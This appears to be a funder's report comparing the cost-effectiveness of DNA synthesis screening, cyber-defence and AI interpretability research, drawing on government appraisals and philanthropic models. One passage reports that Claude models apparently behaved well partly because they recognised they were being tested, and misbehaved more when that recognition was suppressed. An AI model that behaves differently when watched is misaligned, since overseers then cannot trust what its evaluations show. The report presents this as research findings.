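Much of the uncertainty concerns suppliers abroad. IFP counts about 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Hovde and colleagues reported in January 2026 that only one Chinese supplier had declared that it followed the US government's screening framework, although others belong to the consortium and say they screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) that many suppliers in poorer countries face no explicit requirement to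 screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the subject.

### Whether the screening works

A supplier can screen badly and still count towards screening coverage. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, there is no agreed way to verify that a supplier's screening is effective. Under the American framework, suppliers were asked only to attest to their own compliance.

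A few researchers have tested suppliers by placing orders. A 2025 study suggested that many had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, though other experts disputed its methods. The IFP guide draws on one unpublished audit that its writers helped with and two others that they reviewed, from 2023 and 2024. It concludes that screening across the industry cannot reliably stop a determined buyer, and that some suppliers who claim to screen do it poorly. The auditors kept their results private to avoid revealing which suppliers were weak.

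That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves funders with no published failure rate to use in an estimate. The available summary also comes from interested parties. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the guide, and Sentinel Bio also commissioned the RAND study. Industry and government took part in the unpublished audits, which makes the general conclusion more credible. A foundation considering a $100 million grant could reasonably ask to see the results in confidence.

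IFP reports no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. This would be true whether screening had deterred several attackers or nobody had tried.

### Why 90% coverage is not 90% protection

If 90% of suppliers screen orders and each of those catches 90% of dangerous ones, a buyer who tries only one supplier, picked at random, fails 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). A buyer willing to try five suppliers fails only if all five refuse, which happens 35% of the time (0.81⁵). With ten attempts, the failure rate falls to 12%. Screening does not stop a buyer who already knows of a supplier that doesn't screen.

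Protection therefore depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. Let *s* be the chance that a single order succeeds, here 19%, and *r* the chance that a refusal leads to the buyer being caught or giving up. A buyer who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

*s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × r)*

If *r* is 20%, screening stops 46% of such buyers. Raising coverage from 90% to 100% would increase this to 64%, and raising *r* to 50% while keeping coverage at 90% would increase it to 68%. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore be worth as much as signing up the last suppliers. But suppliers told RAND that they had no established channel for reports outside the consortium, knew of no contact for the EU, and did not know what authorities did with the reports.

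Using a model that allows attackers to look for alternatives, RAND estimates that compulsory screening throughout the EU would stop 35% of attacks, with a 90% range of 23% to 49%. Most of the remaining attacks would succeed by ordering from abroad. These estimates rest partly on interviews and expert guesses, but they show that screening coverage can be much higher than the share of attacks stopped.

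IFP is more optimistic about partial coverage. In a model it built with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande, screening achieves almost nothing at low coverage, improves quickly above 50–60%, and gives substantial protection at around 80%. The argument relies on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison is only partly convincing, because police could follow a LoJack signal to the thief, whereas a DNA supplier that doesn't screen will not report anyone, and a buyer can learn about suppliers from other customers.

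If the curve has this shape, the marginal return on a screening grant depends on current coverage. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% would be nearly worthless, while raising it from 60% to 70% could be the best use of the money. The figures above don't show which of these increases a grant would fund. A full public list of the companies that screen would answer the question, but attackers could use it to find the ones that don't.

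Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, could reduce protection even if measured screening coverage among suppliers stays the same. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that they may bypass suppliers' checks on sequences and customers. IFP says that few are in use and that manufacturers could build screening into new machines much more easily than owners could add it later. It also says that nobody works full-time on securing them.

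IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world working full-time on DNA synthesis security and wants five times as many. Assuming a specialist costs $250,000 a year, $100 million would pay for 200 more people for two years. A foundation that gave that much to this field would have to spread it over many years or create most of the organisations that spent it.

### What cyberattacks cost

The FBI's complaint centre received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, but that total is a poor measure of what better software could save. About $6.6 billion of it came from investment scams, and software patches don't stop people from sending money to scammers. Reported losses from ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, were only about $12 million. The ransomware figure leaves out lost business and the cost of repairs, and many victims never report an attack.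 In the same year, a single ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, cost its owner, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion, roughly 250 times the FBI's ransomware total.

Losses of this kind have a heavy tail, meaning that rare events make up a large part of the total. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a piece of Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017, at more than $10 billion. Past averages are unreliable when so much depends on a few events. For example, if ordinary attacks cost a country $1 billion a year and a $20 billion disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. A ten-year record has a 60% chance of containing no disaster, which would make its average $1 billion a year. If it contains one, the average is $3 billion. An analyst using the ten-year average would probably underestimate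 or overestimate the expected loss by half.

Rare, very large losses also affect which defences are worth funding. Protecting hospitals one at a time reduces ordinary losses, but the Change Healthcare and NotPetya attacks did so much damage because many organisations depended on the same service or ran the same vulnerable software. A funder who cares mainly about disasters should look for these shared weak points.

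### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI has made finding software flaws much faster in 2026. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a July white paper, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos identified more than a thousand serious flaws in widely used software in under a month. Some had survived more than twenty years of human review. The white paper gives no figures for how many of the flaws have been fixed, the losses avoided or the cost per fix.

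Repair is slower than discovery. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that, over the year, organisations fully fixed only 54% of known flaws in devices that connect company networks to the internet. The median time to fix them was 32 days. If discoveries multiply while the rate of repair stays the same, the backlog grows. In response, the United States launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026 to coordinate repairs in essential services, and the European Commission has announced a competition for AI-assisted repair.

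The DARPA figures of about $6,600 per test repair and $17,000 per live flaw exclude the cost of installation. If 5,000 small water utilities each need two hours of a technician's time at $50 an hour, installing one patch costs $500,000, or about 75 times as much as producing it. Automatic updates greatly reduce this cost where they exist, but many industrial machines cannot restart without interrupting a service. For their operators, a grant that pays for technicians may prevent more attacks than one that pays for finding flaws.

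### What companies would have paid for anyway

The research firm Gartner projected that organisations worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025, so a $100 million grant equals about four hours of that spending. Much of what a grant pays for would therefore have happened without it. If a hospital chain receives $2 million for security and cuts its own security budget by $1.5 million, its security spending rises by only $500,000, so the counterfactual share of the grant is a quarter. The rest of the grant has in effect paid for whatever the chain did with the money it saved. An evaluation that counted only patched computers would not detect this shift.

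Companies are likely to spend too little on preventing attacks that mainly hurt others. A utility that loses $1 million in an outage has no commercial reason to spend $5 million preventing it, even if the outage would cost its customers $50 million. The problem is worse for open-source software. Thousands of companies may rely on a free program, and each can hope that another will pay to maintain it. Before 2014, OpenSSL, which encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites, received about $2,000 a year in donations. Then researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords and encryption keys, and within weeks large technology companies pledged several million dollars for neglected projects. A grant would have had a high counterfactual share before Heartbleed and a much lower one just afterwards.

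Small public bodies are the other likely exception. A town's water utility may have nobody whose job is security, so a grant would not displace existing spending. Free tools help less there, because somebody has to install them and deal with the results. Both exceptions may be shrinking, because OpenAI's $1 billion programme is aimed at poorly resourced defenders and AI companies have commercial reasons to show that their models can protect open-source software. A funder should ask what these companies already plan to do before counting a project as neglected.

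Philanthropy for cybersecurity has been small by comparison. The Paris Peace Forum lists $160 million from the Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative between 2014 and 2023, $100 million pledged by Craig Newmark Philanthropies in 2022, and a new $100 million commitment from Hewlett for 2026 to 2031. Businesses and governments pay for most security, so a small philanthropic total doesn't prove that the next dollar would do much good, but it suggests that few donors have been looking for gaps in that spending.

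### The missing evidence on AI and cyber risk

The Paris Peace Forum is most concerned about the gap in research on what AI will enable attackers to do. With the French research centre CeSIA, it consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and found no shared record of who funds what. Specialists in AI safety and in cybersecurity define the threat differently, and independent researchers often depend on AI companies for access to the models they want to test. Tests are hard to compare, and tests run with less computing power understate what a model can do. A funder asking how much AI has increased the baseline risk will therefore get different answers from different teams, with no agreed way to choose between them.

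Rapid AI progress makes this worse. The British AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. One American philanthropy told the consultation that it needed at least five months between calling for proposals and paying out grants, so the length of these tasks may double before a grant to study this capability arrives.

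The white paper's most quotable figure, that roughly $1 of philanthropy goes to AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in advancing AI, is less reliable. Its reference gives about $200 million a year for the philanthropy and hundreds of billions for the investment. Those inputs imply a ratio above 1,000 to 1, since 400 times $200 million is only $80 billion. The philanthropic figure also looks too low, because Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to a slightly broader category in 2025. The Paris Peace Forum is seeking partners for its own initiative, and the consultation supports its case better than this ratio does.

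### Interpretability in use

Public accounts do not show how much the world spends on interpretability, because philanthropic totals usually combine it with other safety research and AI companies do not publish their teams' budgets. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, only some of them on interpretability. According to figures quoted by Paris Peace Forum, industry produced 87 of the notable AI models released that year and a university produced one. Most researchers outside the companies therefore study models other than the ones whose release might be dangerous.

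The best-documented uses are at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found internal patterns associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggested that its good behaviour depended partly on detecting that it was being tested. Anthropic still released the model, and also released Claude Opus 4.6 after finding similar signs.

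In both cases, interpretability changed what the developer knew about its tests. Neither published account describes Anthropic cancelling or postponing a release because of what it found inside the model. The findings may have been reassuring enough, the tools may have had little influence, or their influence may have taken forms that would not appear in a public report, such as an earlier change to training. Companies also choose which examples to publish, and outsiders can't see the inspections that found nothing or raised false alarms.

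Funders could get better data at low cost if developers recorded a provisional decision about each release before seeing the interpretability results, and then recorded whether the results changed it. If no decision changed in 40 releases, the true rate of change would probably be below about 7.5%. If several changed, funders would have the first field estimate of how often the research affects release decisions. They would still not know whether the models held back would have caused harm, because nobody would have released them.

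| Intervention | Observed cost | Observed reach | Observed outcome | Missing quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | About £1 per order; £73 to check the customer on a flagged order | 69 of 1,000 suppliers known to screen; five large members of the consortium hold 45–50% of revenue | No known weapon made with synthetic DNA; audits found weak screening | Share of determined buyers stopped |
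| Cyber-defence | $6,600 per test repair; $17,000 per live flaw found; installation extra | 54% of known flaws in one class of device fully fixed within a year | Large yearly losses, incompletely recorded | Losses prevented beyond what private spending would have prevented |
| Interpretability | No separate public total | At least two Claude models examined before release | Signs that models recognised tests; both models released | How often findings change a decision, and the harm this prevents |

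## Government cost-benefit appraisals

Before a government requires companies to report cyberattacks or DNA suppliers to screen their orders, officials usually estimate the rule's costs and benefits. They use much the same quantities as a philanthropist would, but follow standard procedures and often have to publish the result. Several such appraisals exist for cyber-defence and DNA synthesis screening.

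### How officials appraise a safety measure

Officials start with a baseline, a forecast of what will happen if the government does nothing new. They compare several options with it, such as voluntary guidance, a condition attached to public funding, and a law that applies to everyone, and count only the changes from the baseline. If a supplier already screens its orders, officials don't include the benefits or costs of that screening when they appraise a new law.

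American agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with money. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range of $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies also discount later benefits at rates from 2% to 7% a year. Avoiding a $1 billion loss ten years from now is worth $820 million today at a 2% rate and $508 million at 7%.

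Often nobody knows how well a rule will work, but officials can calculate how many incidents it must prevent for its benefits to cover its cost. Economists call this a break-even analysis. Suppose a security rule for hospitals costs $30 million a year. A serious attack costs $250 million in repairs and lost business, and delays to treatment cause five deaths. At $10 million per life, the total harm is $300 million, so the rule breaks even if it prevents one attack every ten years. If hospitals now suffer one such attack every two years, the rule has to prevent 20% of them. Officials can justify the rule if they are confident that it would prevent more than 20%, even if they don't know whether it would prevent 30% or 60%.

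### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Jones's model looked for the best total to spend on AI risk. Shulman and Thornley ask only whether one package of measures against global catastrophes, meaning events that kill at least 5 billion people, is worth its cost to the United States. Their argument goes as follows:

- The risk is substantial. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total of 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
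- The government can reduce the risk at an acceptable price. A package of vaccines, protective equipment, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- Standard methods put a high value on that reduction. It saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. If all the benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.
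- Most of the benefit goes to people already alive. They would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion.

The package's estimated benefits of $517 billion exceed its $400 billion cost, so it passes a cost-benefit test even if the government gives no weight to foreigners or future generations. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs for this estimate. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, their main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

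The weakest step is the estimate that the package would reduce catastrophe risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious inputs, counting only Americans alive today, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.077 percentage points. That is 4% of the total risk if the total is 1.85% per decade, but 42% if the true risk is ten times lower. Someone who doubts the risk estimates can therefore accept the method of valuing lives and still reject the package.

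Shulman and Thornley can defend pandemic spending without relying on forecasts of unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Reducing the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year that the pandemic measures would cost. Those measures make up about 94% of the itemised costs. AI safety and governance, including interpretability, account for at most $10 billion over the decade, and no similar record of past AI catastrophes supports that spending.

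Shulman and Thornley also argue that democracies could adopt this approach, because agencies already use cost-benefit analysis and citizens would pay little more than they would for their own safety. A policy that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might require higher taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care, which voters would reject. Critics reply that cost-benefit tests influence civil servants making routine choices much more than they influence ministers or voters. This is a good objection to using the test as a campaign message, but a government could still use it to decide what to fund while politicians defend the decision in other terms.

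### Two cyber rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software to build in basic security and fix flaws after sale. It became law in 2024, and its main requirements apply from December 2027. The European Commission's *Impact assessment on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* (2022) starts from an estimate that cybercrime cost the world €5.5 trillion a year by 2021. The Commission expected the law to save companies €180–290 billion a year in losses from cyber incidents, and put their compliance costs at up to €29 billion. Even if companies paid that much every year, about a sixth of the lower savings estimate would cover it.

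These benefits look too large. €5.5 trillion is about 7% of the world's economic output in 2021, and the expected saving is 1–2% of the EU's output. Suppose the true saving were a tenth of the lower estimate, or €18 billion a year. It would be less than the law's costs if companies paid €29 billion every year, but would soon exceed them if most of that were a one-off cost. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022), which reviews the Commission's appraisals, allowed the proposal to proceed but required changes to the draft assessment.

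American officials avoided putting a dollar value on such an uncertain benefit. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators of essential services to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The proposed implementing rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the government. Discounted at 2%, that is about $245 million a year.

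CISA gave no dollar value for the benefits, but a rough break-even calculation is possible. The benefit comes from warning other organisations before they are hit, since a report comes too late to prevent the attack it describes. Suppose one attack per decade does as much damage as NotPetya, more than $10 billion. If early reports reduced that damage by a quarter, they would cover the cost of the rule. They would do much less against an attack like the one on Change Healthcare, where most of the harm came from a single company's failure. The reports would also give officials a more complete record of losses for later appraisals.

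CISA had still not issued the final rule in September 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026) describes a public meeting in June where speakers from health care, the car industry and local government complained that the rule would duplicate other reporting duties. Officials did not promise to narrow the rule but asked how they could refine the criteria for each sector, according to the law firm Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). Removing duplication would lower the cost and might not reduce the benefit much, because a second report of the same incident gives the government little new information.

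### The appraisals of DNA screening

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers of custom DNA and RNA to check customers who order potentially dangerous sequences. RAND compared compulsory screening with two weaker options, using a ten-year period and a 4% discount rate. The euro figures below are yearly averages:

| Option | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Attacks stopped |
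|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million | 1% |
| Condition of EU research funding | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million | 6% |
| Compulsory for all | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion | 35% |

Each step up the scale adds more in benefits than in costs. Moving from the funding condition to compulsory screening costs an extra €520 million a year and brings about €3.2 billion in extra benefits. RAND's executive summary gives a higher net benefit for compulsory screening, €4.6 billion a year, because it uses the estimate for 2036, when the DNA market will be larger.

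The European Commission's own appraisal, *European Biotech Act* (2026), uses RAND's benefit estimates but lower costs. For 2027 it compares €2.9 billion of benefits with €176 million of costs, a ratio of 16 to 1. With RAND's cost estimate for that year, €420 million, the ratio would be about 7 to 1. The Commission's costs are lower partly because it counted only suppliers of custom sequences, about half of the companies in RAND's model, but it did not reduce the benefits to match. Leaving the benefits unchanged is reasonable only if orders from the excluded suppliers carry almost no risk.

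Nearly all the expected harm in the appraisal comes from pandemics. The Commission assumes a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that would cost the EU €19.6 trillion, which gives an expected loss of €196 billion a year. Attacks and accidents that affect farming add about €3 billion a year. Screening prevents about 1.5% of the total expected loss, because RAND counts only events that would start in the EU with an order for synthetic DNA.

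The 1% is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, but that forecast was for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and RAND wrongly applies it to an event as harmful as Covid-19. Even at the 100,000-death threshold, the median in the institute's follow-up was only 0.3%.

RAND's break-even analysis shows how much error the case for compulsory screening can survive. On the figures for 2036, screening fails the test if any of these is true:

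- the yearly chance of a large pandemic is below 0.06%
- the average pandemic that screening would stop costs the EU less than €1 trillion
- fewer than 20% of those covered comply
- more than 11% of research stops or leaves the EU, compared with RAND's forecast of 0.6%

RAND estimates that the benefits of screening are only about six times its costs, so the first two thresholds can be this low only if screening brings substantial other benefits, such as protecting farming. RAND also varied only one input at a time. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the average pandemic would have to cost the EU roughly €3–4 trillion for screening to break even. Another Covid-19 would cost far more, but an epidemic that killed 100,000 people worldwide would almost certainly cost less. Whether screening breaks even therefore depends on how many of the epidemics the experts had in mind would grow to the size of Covid-19.

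The Commission states that screening would reduce accident risk by 86%, but RAND assumes that about half of this risk comes from laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, where screening would have no effect. The 86% can therefore apply only to the other half. RAND's euro estimates may already account for this, but a funder who applied 86% to all laboratory accidents would overstate the benefit.

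The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published a similar appraisal for Britain in December 2025. According to Hovde and colleagues, the appraisal found about £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect broadly similar results for the United States. The British and EU results support each other less than they seem to, because RAND adapted its model from the British one.

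### The law on screening in late 2026

Britain, the United States and the EU have each taken an approach close to one of RAND's three options. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) records a question about RAND's appraisal from a member of the House of Lords. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied in February 2026 that officials had invited its authors to present it and would continue to monitor the guidance. The appraisal's favourable ratio had not led to a mandate. By August the government was planning tighter controls on AI in gene-making technology, according to *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) in the Singapore newspaper Berita Harian.

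On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must check customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

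The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a future administration could change it. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market, but neither has become law. RAND's estimate that a funding condition would stop 6% of attacks applies to Europe, and the American figure could be higher if suppliers that serve both covered and privately funded buyers screen all their customers.

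The EU's proposal would cover the whole market, including foreign companies that sell to EU customers, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on it before it becomes law. The American policy could help in the meantime. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. RAND estimates that wider international adoption would increase the net benefit of EU screening by about 50%.

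The new policy also changes the baseline for our foundation, because NIST is to set screening standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. If Congress funds this work, a grant from us for the same work would add less than it would have before the policy. There is a stronger case for funding work on private buyers and on countries without rules.

### How governments' choices differ from philanthropists'

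Most of the cost of a mandate falls outside government. Of the €176 million a year in the Commission's appraisal, public authorities would pay only about €15 million. The largest item is €97 million of research that would be lost or made more expensive, and the rest falls on suppliers and their customers. Governments sometimes limit the burdens they impose on others. The EU, for example, has a "one in, one out" policy under which new administrative burdens on business should be offset by removing old ones. Paperwork for DNA customers makes up most of the new burden in the Biotech Act, and it counts as a burden under this policy however large the benefit.

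Governments and philanthropists can also prefer different options even when they use the same figures. In RAND's comparison, the funding condition has the highest benefit-cost ratio, at 6.6 to 1, compared with 6.2 to 1 for compulsory screening. A philanthropist with a fixed budget looks for the highest return on each dollar, which favors the funding condition. A government that can spread the cost across an industry should choose compulsory screening, because its net benefit is more than four times as large.

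Governments usually divide their spending by department. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) assigns each goal to a lead department and lists £1.83 billion for new biosecurity centres. Of this, £1 billion is for Weybridge (the site of the main animal-health laboratories), £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down, and £250 million for a centre at Harwell. The science department, which wrote the screening guidance, can't take money from the animal laboratories even if screening has a much higher marginal return.

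Ministers can more easily start something new. In October 2026 they announced a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats, with up to £300 million of public funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing credits for their services. Dobler's *Großbritannien gibt 720 Millionen Euro gegen KI-Risiken aus, am meisten für Biosicherheit* (2026) puts British spending against AI risks at about €720 million, most of it for biosecurity.

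None of these appraisals estimates a return on interpretability research. The British government may have made such an estimate for its AI Security Institute, since departments normally write a business case before committing large sums, but don't always publish it. A break-even analysis would be easy but of little use. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, spending $100 million on interpretability breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 6.5 million. No experiment could measure an effect that small, and supporters of many other projects could claim the same, so a finance ministry couldn't use the test to choose among them.

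A philanthropist can also fund work that helps bring about a law, but the estimated return then depends heavily on whose costs are counted. Suppose a foundation spends €2 million on research and advocacy that raises the chance of compulsory EU screening by two percentage points. On RAND's averages, that increase would bring €82 million in expected benefits and impose €13 million in expected costs on others for a single year of the law. The foundation's return is 41 to 1 if it ignores those costs and 34 to 1 if it subtracts them from the benefits. The second figure is the right one for deciding where to spend its own money. If the foundation adds the costs to its own spending, as the formula at the start of this report does, the ratio is about 5 to 1, close to that of the law itself.

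The two percentage points are the hardest part to estimate. The Commission took the benefit estimates in its appraisal from the RAND study that Sentinel Bio had commissioned. But the Commission proposed the law in December 2025, nearly three months before RAND published the study and five months before the Commission published its appraisal. The published study therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, though it may help the law survive the negotiations.

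## Cost-effectiveness models made for philanthropic funders

The official appraisals offer little help to a philanthropist comparing interpretability with DNA screening, so researchers working for philanthropists have built their own models. The earliest, from 2017, counts years of life saved by preventing human extinction. Later ones mostly count things that are easier to observe, such as research done, minutes of video watched or citations in official documents.

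### Years of life saved by preventing extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, compare preventing extinction by a biological weapon with preventing smaller attacks. They use this formula:

*cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)*

*C* is the cost of the protection, *N* the number of events expected in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each, and *R* the fraction of the risk that the protection removes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set *C* at $250 billion, a rough figure for bringing the world's health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. The World Bank thought such standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume the standards would also remove 1% of the extinction risk. To estimate *L*, they assume that without an extinction, Earth would have a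 population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, and they round the total to 10¹⁶ life-years.

They estimate the remaining quantity, the chance of extinction, in three ways:

| Basis of the risk estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Pandemics caused by risky laboratory research, 1 in 10,000 of which leads to extinction | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
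| Extrapolation from death tolls in past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The same protection costs at least $250,000 per life-year if it only prevents attacks that kill up to 100,000 people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity work. But their comparison leaves out ordinary pandemics, the main thing the World Bank expected the money to prevent. If one pandemic a century killed 50 million people, as influenza did in 1918, preventing 20% of that harm would cost about $500 per life-year, which is well within the range for reducing extinction risk. A funder could therefore support the health systems without making any assumptions about the next 1.6 million years.

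The very low costs per life-year come mostly from the size of *L*. Removing 1% of a 2% risk lowers the chance of extinction by two basis points, so the project costs $125 billion per basis point. The highest threshold NunoSempere collected was $20 billion. Anyone who uses those thresholds would therefore find the project far too expensive, even though it costs only 12 cents per life-year. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 5% a year, the cost per life-year rises to between $1,300 and $52,000 with the survey's risk estimates, and to at least $190,000 with the other two.

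They intended the figures for comparing orders of magnitude and advised funders to pay for better risk estimates before committing large sums. The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticised the estimates they used.

### Research-years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published models that compare programmes meant to draw people into AI safety research. They measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, so they do not need a probability of extinction. One unit is a year's work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, which means making AI models harder to fool. A professor's year counts as 10 units, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as 0.1. Work on a topic that the Center considers ten times as relevant counts ten times as much. The Center estimates what participants would research over the next 60 years with and without the programme,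 values each year's work 20% less than the previous year's, and adds up the difference.

| Programme | Cost | Research-years gained | Research-years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Salary and costs of one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Prize for detecting hidden faults in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
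| Workshop at a large conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event is estimated to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, mainly because it cost about 1,700 times less. Its estimated benefit is only 3.5 times as large. Because the event cost so little, another $5,200 of unrecorded staff time would halve this ratio.

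The benefit is also an assumption. At about $15 per participant, the budget implies roughly 350 people, so the modelled benefit averages 0.4 research-years per person. The organisers' rough count of participants included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The analysts asked people familiar with the programmes how much attending would shift a researcher's later work, then assumed a very slight shift that lasts for years. They acknowledged that this method was not robust. If the true effect were a hundred times smaller, the event would produce 290 research-years per $1 million and rank below the prize.

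A ratio of 29,000 is also of little use for estimating what our foundation's next $100 million would achieve, because that sum would pay for 19,000 such parties. The analysts noted that social events are harder to expand than workshops or prizes.

The choice between students and established researchers depends heavily on the 20% annual discount. Under it, one research-year today is worth six in eight years' time, when today's undergraduates might be finishing their doctorates. For someone who thinks safety research will become 20% more valuable each year, because the AI models it studies will be closer to the dangerous ones, a research-year today is worth only 0.23 of one in eight years. The value of the students' later work differs by a factor of 26 between these two assumptions.

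The Center used the models to evaluate its own programmes and said the models should support decisions, not determine them. They could help our foundation choose between two ways of training interpretability researchers, but they could not compare either with synthesis screening or cyber-defence, because they count only work done by researchers. The models measure benefit in research-years, so they would assign no value to a supplier's decision to stop shipping dangerous DNA.

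### Simulated projects

Rethink Priorities analyzed extinction risk again in 2023, using twelve hypothetical projects that cost $100 million each. The analysis counts only people who live within the next 120 to 180 years, so the result doesn't depend on a vast future population. It uses four inputs for each project: the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the reduction in risk if it is good, and the size of the harm if it is bad.

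The most cautious hypothetical project reduces existential risk by about 0.2 basis points per $1 billion and saves 13 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with about 19 for malaria nets. A more optimistic one reduces risk by 3.2 basis points per $1 billion and saves 374 years per $1,000. The most effective one, which Rethink Priorities considers implausible, saves 67,125 years per $1,000. These estimates differ entirely because of their inputs, none of which came from a real project.

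On these assumptions, a project is ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets if it reduces existential risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion. A $100 million grant to interpretability would have to reduce the risk by about 0.15 basis points to meet that threshold, and a funder still has to judge whether interpretability can achieve that reduction.

The chance that a project makes things worse also matters a lot in the model. Two of the twelve projects differ only in the chance that any effect is good, which is 90% for one and 55% for the other. The first reduces risk by an expected 7.2 basis points per $1 billion, and the second by 3.5. A funder who maximises expected benefit would still prefer either project to malaria nets. But for a funder with even a slight aversion to doing harm or making no difference, every project with a 45% chance that any effect is bad is worse than doing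 nothing.

Rethink Priorities also built a public tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, that lets users enter their own ranges for such inputs. Like Jones's simulation, it repeats the calculation with random inputs, here 150,000 times, and averages the results. This works well for malaria nets, but for existential risk projects the average may be positive in one run and negative in the next if the user allows for a long future.

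This happens because nearly all the value comes from very rare cases in which the project prevents or causes human extinction and humanity would spread through the galaxy if it survived. If such a case occurs once in a million draws, a run of 150,000 has a 14% chance of including one. A run that includes a case where the project causes extinction, but none where it prevents it, will have a negative average. Rethink Priorities found that the results stabilize after billions of draws. But running more draws can't show whether the user chose the right ranges, or whether inputs that the tool draws independently are related. If projects were more likely to backfire in the same worlds where humanity would expand fastest, their expected value could be hugely negative.

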